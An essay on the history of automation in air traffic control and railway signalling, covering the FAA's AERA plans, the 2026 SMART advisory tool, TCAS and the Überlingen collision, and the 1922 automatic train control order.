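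The computers that entered service in 1973 labelled the aircraft on the radar screen and printed each flight's route on a paper strip, but controllers had to compare the routes in their heads. If the radar processing failed, they could tip the screen flat and identify the aircraft with plastic markers called shrimp boats, according to Nelson (2024) in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*. Gary Nelson is an engineer who worked on the automation plan at MITRE, the FAA's research contractor.

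Two jets flying head-on, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. Two minutes before they lose separation, they are 37 miles apart. Suppose the controller needs 50 seconds to notice the problem, choose a manoeuvre and hear the pilot read it back, and the aircraft needs another 30 seconds to respond. That leaves 40 seconds, provided the pilot understands the instruction the first time and no third aircraft is in the way.

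Seeing a conflict sooner makes it easier to solve. An aircraft that has to move 5 miles sideways in two minutes must turn by about 18 degrees, but with ten minutes' notice a turn of less than 4 degrees is enough. But predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. If the wind forecast is wrong by 10 knots, an aircraft's predicted position will be off by less than 2 miles after ten minutes, but by 5 miles, the whole separation minimum, after half an hour. A computer that predicts 30 minutes ahead will therefore warn of some conflicts that would never have happened.

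By 1981 controllers had conflict alert, software that extended radar tracks about two minutes into the future and warned if two aircraft would come too close. It left the controller to decide how to keep them apart. Nelson recalls that automatic conflict detection was known as the "snitch patch" and drew mixed reactions. The nickname suggests that controllers saw it partly as a way to catch their errors.

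### Why the FAA wanted more

The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) proposed a system that would project flight plans 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find the conflicts, solve them and send the solutions to the aircraft. AERA originally stood for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. The FAA wanted to save airlines fuel, get more work out of each controller, handle more flights at little extra cost, and reduce errors.

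Its best example was the route from New York to Washington. Pilots leaving La Guardia wanted to cruise at 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but until shortly before the paper appeared, FAA procedures held them at 16,000 to 17,000 feet to keep them clear of traffic above. As a result, their aircraft burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel. The FAA calculated that if the two streams of traffic had mixed freely, a potential conflict would have arisen only 1 percent of the time. The restriction existed because controllers could not coordinate so many individual clearances (instructions that permit an aircraft to fly a particular route or height), even though the sky had plenty of room. The FAA also estimated that a 3 percent saving in fuel could raise airline profits by 30 percent.

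The argument for automating air traffic control differs from the one for automating missile warning. Controllers had enough time to deal with any single conflict but not enough attention to deal with many at once. They therefore used rigid procedures that prevented most conflicts but made airlines use more fuel.

### What each phase would have moved to the machine

The FAA did not intend to automate everything at once. Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, set out six packages that would move the work to the computer step by step:

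| Package | What the computer would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 1.01 | Predict each flight's path and warn of conflicts with other aircraft, terrain or restricted airspace | Find a solution and give the instruction |
| AERA 1.02 | Also check longer routes and moving storms, and issue reminders of planned instructions | Find a solution and give the instruction |
| AERA 2.01 | Suggest a general type of manoeuvre | Fill in the details |
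| AERA 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions and transmit the chosen one | Choose and approve |
| AERA 2.03 | Offer one solution, then transmit the instruction unless the controller objects | Approve the solution and, if necessary, veto the instruction |
| AERA 3 | Solve routine conflicts and transmit the instructions by itself | Supervise and deal with unusual situations |

The first two packages automate the detection of problems and much of their assessment. AERA 2 begins to automate decisions. In 2.02, an instruction that the controller ignores never reaches the aircraft, but in 2.03, once the controller has approved a solution, the computer converts it into an instruction and sends it unless the controller steps in. With AERA 3, the controller is on the loop for all routine traffic.

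Even the early packages depended on controllers to enter the instructions they gave pilots, because the computer needed them to predict each flight's path. If a controller approved a new altitude by radio but forgot to type it in, the computer would check a path the aircraft was no longer flying. Lipps and Swedish called good practice in entering these changes critical to the accuracy of all the other functions.

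They also wrote that full automation "may never be completely achieved", and gave safety, training and acceptance by controllers as reasons not to go too quickly. The FAA had therefore built caution into the plan early on, well before it was cancelled.

### The controller as supervisor

In the FAA's 1981 description, the controller would become "the manager of AERA", who could inspect or change the computer's work at any point and would take over situations too complicated for it. The system would need fewer sectors, and each controller would oversee more aircraft. Nelson, who joined the AERA 3 work in 1989, wanted to go further and take people out of second-by-second control altogether. He thought automation should make the fastest and most local decisions, with people supervising at a higher level.

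He also saw that automating the sector controller's job meant automating its connections to other jobs, which the programme's software writers had not dealt with. Besides separating aircraft, sector controllers carry out requests from traffic flow managers, who limit how many flights enter a crowded area or head for a busy airport. If nobody is working in the sector, a computer has to receive those requests and balance them against the need for separation. Nelson had an idea for doing this with something like prices, which would show how much each restriction burdened the flights it affected, but he never got as far as a demonstration.

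The hardest question was what would happen when the computers failed, because aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait as trains can. Under the FAA's plan, AERA would continually prepare backup clearances and store them at neighbouring centres and other sites, to be sent to aircraft if a centre failed. Traffic would then thin out until the remaining controllers could keep aircraft apart with whatever equipment still worked. The plan relied on the clearances reaching aircraft while traffic was still dense, and on controllers being able to direct traffic by hand after months of supervising the automated system.

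### The strike of 1981

In August 1981, members of the controllers' union, PATCO, went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. In *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, Domogala writes that the AERA project began after the strike and would have replaced "those pesky and disruptive controllers" if it had succeeded.

The idea of automating controllers' work can't have originated with the strike. The FAA published its AERA concept on 24 March, more than four months before the strike, and cited MITRE studies of controller productivity from 1971 and 1976. One of Nelson's colleagues also showed him a 1973 report that anticipated AERA 3. Higher productivity was already one of the FAA's stated aims before the strike. But the strike probably made the idea more attractive, because the FAA had lost most of its controllers and had an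 obvious interest in needing fewer of them.

The strike did have a lasting effect on how the FAA managed traffic flow. With so few people left to work the sectors, the FAA had to limit traffic centrally, and according to Nelson, flow management became a separate activity at this time. Aircraft now spent many of their delays on the ground before departure instead of in holding patterns near their destination.

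### Why AERA ended in 1994

AERA needed new computers and workstations, which the FAA planned to buy under a much larger programme, the Advanced Automation System (AAS). Under a 1985 plan, the first AAS computers would arrive in late 1992, the first AERA software would be working in 1993, and AERA 2 and 3 would be in place by 2000. IBM beat Hughes in a design competition and began development. According to Nelson, Congress cancelled the AAS in 1994, along with most of AERA.

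Nelson had worked on the AAS's cost-benefit analysis, which MITRE carried out in two rounds between 1984 and 1989. The analysts found that the benefits to airlines and other airspace users, mainly from more direct and efficient flights, would comfortably outweigh the costs. But the FAA had also promised that modernisation would reduce its own costs, and they found that it would not. The old workstation had one main screen, while the new one had three larger displays and its own processors, so maintenance would cost more. The plan would merge about 180 approach control facilities into roughly 23 large centres, which might allow staff cuts, but controllers at busier facilities earned more. Nelson writes that the overall effect on staff and running costs was "at best neutral", and the FAA would also have to pay for a very large purchase.

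The price of that purchase also rose. In 1987, MITRE's analysts made their own estimate of the risk of overruns, which was much higher than the FAA's. Nelson remembers that by 1994 the official budget had risen to match their prediction. He concludes that Congress looked at the government's growing bill and gave too little weight to the benefits to other people.

Nelson is not a neutral witness, because he regretted the cancellation. He was also writing 30 years later and no longer had the exact results. But his central finding weakened the case for his own programme, which makes it more believable. He admits that the people involved have reached "no clear consensus" on what went wrong. Many of his colleagues blamed a "big bang" approach that tried to replace too much at once, but he disagrees.

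Reports by the GAO, Congress's auditors, support a less flattering explanation, which is that the software project failed. The FAA and IBM underestimated the difficulty of the work, the agency kept changing its requirements, and the estimated cost roughly tripled from $2.5 billion as the schedule slipped by years. This fits Nelson's story about money, since late software is a major reason projects become expensive. He and the auditors differ mostly over whether Congress should have kept paying.

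There is less evidence that controllers stopped AERA 3. Nelson calls the end of human sector controllers a sensitive subject because of the risks and the job losses. But the FAA had set up teams of controllers to work on each phase, and he thinks the engineers had some success in persuading the AERA 3 team that supervising would be better than high-pressure tactical control. PATCO no longer existed by then. Safety objections could have become decisive later, but AERA 3 never got far enough for anyone to test whether it was safe. Domogala has other criticisms of AERA 3, including that it relied too heavily on collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpit, but he offers no evidence that they caused the cancellation.

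AERA was therefore a failed project and should not count as a refusal to let machines separate aircraft. Congress stopped paying for the computers, and nobody ever settled whether controllers or computers should make the decisions. If the AAS had arrived on time and within budget, controllers, regulators or Congress might have either accepted or rejected AERA's last phase.

By 2011, the only AERA function that Nelson knew to be in operational use was a version of the tool that compares flight plans and warns of conflicts, which was part of the first package. It helped controllers without taking any decisions away from them, and it could run without the rest of the AAS.

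### The 1998 panel draws a line

Four years after the cancellation, the National Research Council's panel on air traffic control gave the principled argument that the decision had lacked. Its report, *The Future of Air Traffic Control*, recommended high levels of automation for gathering, combining and presenting information. For decisions, it said the computer should do no more than recommend an option, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale, unless uncertainty and risk were both low.

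The panel's reasons were largely the supervision problems that Bainbridge had described, along with a concern that controllers might work less well as a team. The panel argued that anyone who wanted to go beyond a recommendation would first have to show how the design prevented these problems and how controllers could recover when the automation failed.

By this standard, the first AERA packages and the suggestions in AERA 2 would have been acceptable, but AERA 3 would have needed a much stronger case. Nelson saw decisions about separating aircraft as fast, local and repetitive, and so suited to a machine. The panel gave more weight to cases where the weather changes, a pilot misunderstands or the equipment fails. Both descriptions are accurate for some of the traffic, so the case for automating separation depends heavily on whether software can tell the routine cases from the others before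 it acts.

### What human control costs in capacity

The panel's caution has a downside, and simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center give the best indication of how large it might be. Prevot and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, tested a system much like AERA 3. Software looked for conflicts and sent solutions directly to the aircraft by data link. Controllers supervised and handled the problems the software passed to them.

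The experiment took place over four afternoons in early 2010. Twelve active or recently retired controllers staffed eight sector positions in two areas, under three supervisors. Each run lasted three hours and included more than 2,200 aircraft, and traffic was on average twice as dense as it was at the time. The researchers added thunderstorms that grew and faded, and periods when aircraft had to meet arrival times. They varied the traffic so that controllers would experience both boredom and overload. The controllers worked one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks.

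Prevot and colleagues concluded that, with further refinement, automated separation could routinely handle very high traffic and be acceptable to controllers. Earlier experiments in the same laboratory had compared manual and automated ways of solving traffic conflicts at one, two and three times normal traffic. Controllers who solved conflicts by hand fell behind as traffic grew.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why. A sector with 15 aircraft contains 105 pairs that might come into conflict:

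15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105

With 30 aircraft there are 435 pairs. The two aircraft in most pairs will never come near each other, but the work of checking the pairs roughly quadruples when the traffic doubles. A computer can easily do four times as many comparisons, while a controller has to ignore some pairs, hand part of the sector to a colleague or limit the number of aircraft that enter.

If automation allowed twice as many aircraft in real traffic, keeping every separation decision with a person would give up half of the possible capacity. That is a rough upper estimate of automation's benefit at this density. The researchers chose to simulate double the traffic, so the figure of two isn't a measured limit, and three-hour runs cannot show how well controllers would intervene after years of supervising automation. Doubling the capacity of high-altitude sectors also wouldn't double the number of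 flights. Nelson points out that the bottlenecks are mainly around the destination airports, where better separation of cruising aircraft does little to create more runway space.

The number of aircraft pairs also makes a software failure worse. If the software stopped with 30 aircraft in the sector, the controller would have to take over checking all 435 pairs at once. The extra capacity is safe only if the traffic can thin out faster than conflicts develop, which the FAA's designers tried to arrange in 1981.

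### Simple flights at Maastricht

The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. Engineers there and researchers at Delft University of Technology have been exploring a way to fully automate the control of simple flights, which cross the airspace with little need for intervention, and leave the rest to human controllers.

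This approach divides the job by aircraft, whereas AERA's packages divided it by task. It fits the 1998 panel's advice fairly well, since the machine would decide only where uncertainty is low. It also lets a centre start with a few flights and add more as it gains experience, without a sudden change in who controls the sector.

Automating only the simple flights is difficult because they share the sky with complicated ones. A simple flight can become complicated when a storm forces a nearby aircraft to turn towards it. Somebody then has to decide which of the two should move, and the controller may need to take charge of an aircraft that he or she has not been following. A long warning time makes this manageable, but the controller still needs to know enough about the automated traffic to take it over. If keeping track of that traffic takes as much attention as controlling it, the automation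 saves little work.

### The FAA's AI tool of 2026

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI-supported tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington's three main airports. According to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026), SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. It predicts where congestion will develop so that staff can consider changing schedules and routes hours or days ahead.

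SMART has no authority to separate aircraft, and the FAA has stated that it cannot "take over control of an aircraft". FAA specialists in Washington review its output and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia. The recommendations then go to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), local controllers make that decision. Either way, a person must approve a change before it happens, and usually has far more than a few minutes to consider it.

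SMART therefore automates part of flow management, the job that grew out of the 1981 strike. When Nelson worked with the FAA's flow managers in the early 2000s, he was struck by how much they still did by hand. Controllers still decide which of two converging aircraft should turn, the central function of AERA.

Before the launch, Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, promised that AI would provide information to controllers and would enter the airspace as "a slow roll", Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026). He added that the tools under consideration were not the advanced general-purpose models that had raised wider safety concerns. The FAA is using SMART in the role he described, but has introduced it faster than he suggested. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the agency announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres in the country.

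A month earlier, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to suspend the tool until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards that SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. A 90-day period starting at the launch would have ended on 20 December, well after the FAA announced the expansion. The announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. But Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman from Virginia, said that talking to the FAA's administrator had eased some of his concerns, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

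NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that NATCA, the controllers' current union, told reporters it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers. The FAA had involved controllers more in AERA, which had a controller team for each phase. Leaving controllers out is easier to defend for a planning tool like SMART than for one that gives orders to aircraft, but local staff still have to judge whether SMART's recommendations make sense.

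The FAA reports that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between its launch and the November announcement, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours of flying time in total. The results are early and mostly from a limited area, and the FAA has not published a comparison with what its staff would have achieved without the tool. They give little support either to large claims for SMART or to fears about it. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that some sceptics also doubt that software first built for airline dispatchers can cope with all of American airspace.

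Dave Riley, a former controller who spent more than 20 years at the FAA, told NPR that he was not worried about SMART going rogue, because people would still keep the aircraft apart. He complained that it would do little about the shortage of controllers. The FAA is thousands short of full staffing, and many controllers work compulsory overtime. SMART may spare them some of the worst peaks in traffic, but it cannot run a sector without a controller.

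## Collision-avoidance orders that outrank the controller

In 1981, the year it published its plan for AERA, the FAA decided to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device that tells pilots directly how to avoid a collision. Its instructions now take precedence over the controller's in the last half-minute before a possible collision.

The search for a collision-avoidance system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the early 1970s manufacturers had several designs that worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would give too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports and that crews would stop believing them. After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. European countries began to require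 it in 2000.

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals and reports the aircraft's altitude. About once a second, TCAS sends its own signal to nearby transponders. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, a directional antenna gives its bearing, and a series of replies shows how fast the gap is closing. TCAS needs no ground equipment, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

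The FAA's guide to TCAS explains that alerts depend mainly on time, not distance. The basic formula is

seconds to closest approach = distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

For two aircraft 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at 718 knots, this gives

7.11 ÷ 718 × 3,600 ≈ 36 seconds

These figures come from two aircraft that collided over Germany in 2002, 36 seconds after TCAS measured that distance.

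The formula works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, the two would be 0.6 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they met, and a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for an advisory at cruising altitude. It applies a similar test to height and alerts the crew only if the other aircraft fails both.

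Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS gives a warning ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and get ready. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The times are shorter at lower altitudes, and close to the ground TCAS gives no advisories. Longer times would protect more airspace but cause more unnecessary alarms.

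The software chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting both and comparing how much vertical distance each would put between the aircraft. It avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude if it can. It assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. That leaves 30 seconds for the manoeuvre, enough to move about 750 feet, and the target at cruising altitude is 600 feet. A pilot who takes 15 seconds to consult the controller first will move only about 500 feet.

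If both aircraft have TCAS, the first one to select a direction sends the other a message that rules out the same direction, so the second selects the opposite one. Sometimes both select the same direction at the same moment, such as a climb, and the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number then reverses its choice. The crews don't need to speak to each other or know what the other has been told.

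### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, on courses that crossed at right angles, and a centre in Zurich was controlling both. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the controller had to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the required separation. He was busy with a delayed Airbus on another screen and gave the instruction a minute too late.

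| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | He finishes speaking and the Tupolev begins to descend. TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says, "It says climb." The instructor in command answers, "He is guiding us down" |
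| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev crew had been following the Boeing on their display for more than a minute before the first warning, and they were uneasy about it. Then a controller urgently told them to descend because of crossing traffic, which seemed to settle what they should do. He repeated the instruction and said the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, ahead and to the right. It was to their left and already descending. The investigators believe the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

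The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either set of orders alone would probably have prevented the collision. Simulations showed that the two aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. The controller's instruction was late, but the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude when the aircraft met, so the Boeing would have passed above it if the Boeing had stayed level.

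### Rules, staffing and equipment

The rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had spread its guidance across several documents. The warning not to manoeuvre against an advisory appeared in an annex made up mostly of technical specifications, while another document left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but it also described the controller's instructions as a more important protection than TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could easily suggest to a pilot that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's pilots had also never practised responding to advisories in a simulator.

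Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one was resting in a lounge, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was working with two screens and two radio frequencies. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, and he did not know that this had switched off a visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone lines were also down for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and rang Zurich eleven times without getting through. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, which ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

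The version of TCAS on both aircraft also had a weakness. It could reverse its orders if a crew did the opposite of what it had been told, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost side by side, so they never met this condition. Engineers had already developed a software change that, according to a later simulation, would have reversed the orders in time to prevent the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and an FAA test centre evaluated a revised form of the change (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018), and it then became part of version 7.1, whose standards were approved in 2008.

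### The earlier warning from Japan

The same conflict had nearly killed far more people 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Japan cleared a Boeing 747 to climb through the altitude of a DC-10 whose path it was about to cross. He realised the mistake when the aircraft were about 10 miles apart and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

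Both aircraft descended. The 747's captain could see the DC-10's vapour trail, judged that descending would work, and assumed the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. According to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022), published by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft, carrying 677 people between them, missed each other by about 130 feet. Fullbrook (2002), writing in an aviation magazine, put the distance at 33 feet. The last-second manoeuvre injured a hundred people on the 747.

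The 747's captain had daylight and excellent visibility, an advantage the Tupolev's crew lacked, but it didn't help him enough. The Japanese investigators concluded that pilots at high speed and altitude cannot reliably judge another aircraft's motion by eye until it is very close. The BFU found that at Überlingen the other aircraft would have looked small for most of the approach, then seemed to grow rapidly in the last few seconds.

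The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) had described the contradictory orders by June 2001, a year before the collision at Überlingen, Germany. Japanese investigators later asked for international rules that would give the advisory priority over the controller, but the Überlingen collision had already happened by the time Fullbrook reported this.

### The rule of precedence

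ICAO then changed its rules. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else or they think they can see the other aircraft, unless following it would clearly endanger their aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A controller who learns that a pilot is following an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path, and is not responsible for separating it from nearby aircraft until the pilot returns to the original clearance or accepts a new one.

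The exception matters because TCAS has very little information about the aircraft's own situation. For example, alarms for nearby ground or dangerous wind take priority over its spoken orders. A pilot with a good reason can refuse an order to climb, but staying level is much safer than descending, since the other aircraft has probably been told to descend. The rule therefore lets the pilot refuse an order but not freely choose another manoeuvre.

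### Do pilots obey?

The FAA found that pilots did not follow most of the initial collision-avoidance advisories that reversed their vertical direction, such as an order to climb while they were descending. Controllers also found these manoeuvres disruptive. The designers therefore changed the software. In many such encounters, version 7.0 first tells crews to reduce their rate of climb or descent, and gives a stronger order only if that does not work.

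Other pilots misunderstood TCAS and did the opposite of what it instructed. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but *TCAS II version 7.1*, a reference article on the system, reports many cases in Europe in which pilots climbed or descended faster. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". Pilots could also overdo a correct response. Early studies had suggested that 90 percent of conflicts would need an altitude change of less than 300 feet, but in service the aircraft often moved much further, which caused problems for controllers.

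These findings suggest that pilots disobey for reasons besides distrust of machines. Some orders were unclear, and others required an abrupt change that seemed wrong from the cockpit. Clearer wording and gentler manoeuvres could improve compliance without giving TCAS more power.

Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot, starting with the A380. The autopilot flies the advisory while the pilots monitor it, and they can disconnect it and take over. This moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop. It also removes two of the problems above, because an autopilot doesn't mishear orders or pull harder than necessary. On aircraft without this function, pilots still fly the manoeuvre by hand.

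### Why the machine got the authority

A controller cannot reliably resolve a conflict in 35 seconds. The Zurich radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and the controller's first instruction took almost eight seconds to say. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, as soon as the radio frequency was free. If the controller had heard them and immediately given another eight-second instruction, the Tupolev's crew would have had about five seconds to react.

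TCAS also has a much narrower task than the one planned for AERA. It chooses up or down for a few seconds, using distance, closing speed and altitude, and then the controller takes over again. It does not have to plan routes, work around storms or get aircraft to an airport on time. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet is usually only a nuisance, so the expected-value comparison strongly favours TCAS.

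TCAS can still cause an accident, because it relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports and on the other pilot not doing something that defeats the advisory. The FAA's safety study predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but cut the total to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, and regulators accepted the added risk in exchange for that reduction.

They also had evidence from real flights before they made it compulsory. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers watched how it performed. Five years later, Piedmont's pilots could act on the advisories during another 1,200 hours. United and Northwest then flew more than 4,000 hours with equipment close to the production version.

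The strongest argument for putting TCAS above the controller is that it gives the two crews coordinated orders, whereas a controller who speaks to one aircraft may not know what the other is doing. This works only if both crews obey. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but added that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In an ordinary conflict between two aircraft, a pilot who follows personal judgment instead makes the outcome less predictable for everyone else.

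Überlingen is therefore a difficult case for anyone who treats human control as good in itself. The controller gave an order, an experienced pilot considered and rejected the contrary order from TCAS, and 71 people died. Both men had control over what the Tupolev did, but neither knew that the Boeing was descending. Human control is valuable when the person has information or judgment that the machine lacks and enough time to use it. If Skyguide had kept a second controller at work and the visual alert switched on, the controller would have had both a few minutes earlier, and TCAS would probably not have issued an order.

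## Railway signalling and automatic train control

Unlike an aircraft, a train can stop, so the equipment that protects it usually only has to apply the brakes. Such equipment was in use before the First World War, but railways, regulators and unions argued for decades about whether the driver should be able to overrule it.

### Who controls a train

A signaller decides where each train goes and sets its route by moving the points (the sections of rail that steer a train onto one track or another) and clearing the signals along the way. Interlocking equipment prevents the signaller from setting signals and points in conflicting positions. Once one train has a route across a junction, for example, the interlocking blocks every route that would cut across it. By the late 1920s, American dispatchers could control many miles of line from one office. The same kind of locking protected them from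 their own mistakes, according to *The Maintainers of Safety and Efficiency* (Williams, 2008), a history of the signalmen's union.

Away from junctions, railways divide the line into blocks and normally allow only one train into each at a time. Many use track circuits to detect trains. A weak current runs through the rails and holds a relay up. When a train arrives, its wheels short the circuit, the relay drops and the signal behind the train changes to stop. A broken wire or a flat battery also makes the relay drop, so most faults stop trains unnecessarily instead of letting them collide.

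The driver then has to obey the signals. At 70 mph a train covers more than 100 feet a second and may need most of a mile to stop, so a driver who brakes only on seeing a red signal may be too late. Railways therefore place a warning signal, called a distant signal in Britain, well before the stop signal. If the driver misses or ignores the signals, train protection applies the brakes. The driver acts while the machine monitors and can intervene, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement with a person on the loop.

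### Why stopping is easier to hand over than driving

Before a machine starts a train, it must verify that the line is clear, the route is right and nobody is caught in the doors. An error in any of these checks may kill someone. A machine that can only stop trains needs much less information. It can brake when information is missing, and a needless stop usually delays the train by only a few minutes.

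The minutes add up, however. Inspectors monitored one early device on the Chesapeake & Ohio, a railway in Virginia, from August 1921 to January 1922. By their count, in Railway Signal Engineer's *Automatic Train Control Hearing Is Concluded at Washington* (1922), it caused one needless stop for every 1,066 miles that locomotives ran on the equipped line. On a busier line with 40 trains a day, each travelling 100 miles, that rate would produce nearly four needless stops a day:

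40 × 100 ÷ 1,066 ≈ 3.8

Each stop could also delay the trains behind. In March 1922, a better-established device on the Chicago & Eastern Illinois averaged one needless stop every 7,909 miles, or about one every two days on the same imaginary line.

Stopping a train can also cause harm. Automatic braking can pull a long freight train apart on a slope, and a passenger train may stop in a tunnel or on a bridge. A stopped train is safe only if the next train receives warning of it.

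### The order of 1922

In 1920 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, the power to make railways install train control. On 13 June 1922 the commission ordered 49 railways, chosen mainly because they earned at least $25 million a year, to equip one full passenger division each by the start of 1925. A division was the stretch of line that one locomotive normally worked.

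The commission cited 26,297 head-on and rear-end collisions between 1906 and 1921, which had killed 4,326 people. Train control could have prevented only some of these. Of the collisions that the commission had investigated, 80 between 1911 and March 1922 happened on lines with automatic signals after drivers failed to observe or obey the signals. Those 80 collisions killed 416 people.

Railway Signal Engineer's *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922) summarises the railways' objections. The railways argued that no device was ready, they needed time to test newer types, they were already cooperating, the order covered too much track, and they could not afford it. They also wanted the commission to find out first whether the same money would save more lives if spent on ordinary signals, interlocking, steel carriages, or bridges to replace level crossings.

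The commission replied that train control would still be necessary after the railways had done all of that. It blamed the railways for the state of the technology, because they had done little to develop it after an official board recommended doing so in 1911. The complaint was fair, but the commission didn't answer the question about the best use of the money, since train control could be necessary eventually and still be a poor choice for the next million dollars.

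### What the tests showed

The devices in the tests used ramps, which were raised rails beside the track that touched a shoe on the locomotive as it passed. Inspectors from the commission and the railways' own association watched three such installations. They counted one operation each time an equipped locomotive passed a ramp:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| All operations | 659,875 |
| Proper caution operations | 2,053 |
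| Proper stop operations | 945 |
| Needless stops caused by the device | 414 |
| Needless stops caused by failures of the ordinary signals | 418 |
| False clears (the device showed no danger when there was some) | 15 |

The commission considered the new device's record good because the signals the railways already trusted had caused as many needless stops. But only a little more than half of all the stops were justified.

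The false clears matter more. A false clear could happen only when the device should have warned or stopped the train, which was on about 3,000 of the 659,875 occasions. There were fifteen false clears, so the device failed about once in every 200 occasions when somebody might have needed it. The rate across all occasions is much lower, about one in 44,000, because on nearly all of them the line was clear and there was no danger to miss.

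This would be a poor record for a train's only protection, but the device backed up a driver who nearly always obeyed the signals. Suppose a driver misses one restrictive signal in 1,000. If driver and device fail independently, both will fail at only one restrictive signal in 200,000. The advantage shrinks if drivers become less careful because they trust the device. When a commissioner asked about this in 1922, one inventor assured him that drivers would stay just as alert.

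### The dispute over the forestaller

A forestaller is a control that lets an alert driver prevent an automatic brake application. The installations on the Chicago & Eastern Illinois and the Chesapeake & Ohio both had one. The railway association's draft specifications allowed forestallers, but in 1922 the commission removed them from the rules for simple train stops. It reasoned that an automatic stop was supposed to eliminate human judgment.

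H. H. Orr, the signal engineer of the Chicago & Eastern Illinois, had told the commission that his railway wanted an alert driver to keep control of the train. He said a driver would have to release the brakes deliberately. Commissioner McChord asked whether a driver might do it thoughtlessly. Orr did not think so and said he had never heard of a case.

The 1922 rules did allow forestalling in more elaborate systems that also enforced a low speed limit, as the specifications reprinted in *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* (1924) show. The railways complained that this forced them to choose between a simple train stop, which would halt a train at every stop signal even where the operating rules allowed it to continue slowly, and speed control, which cost more.

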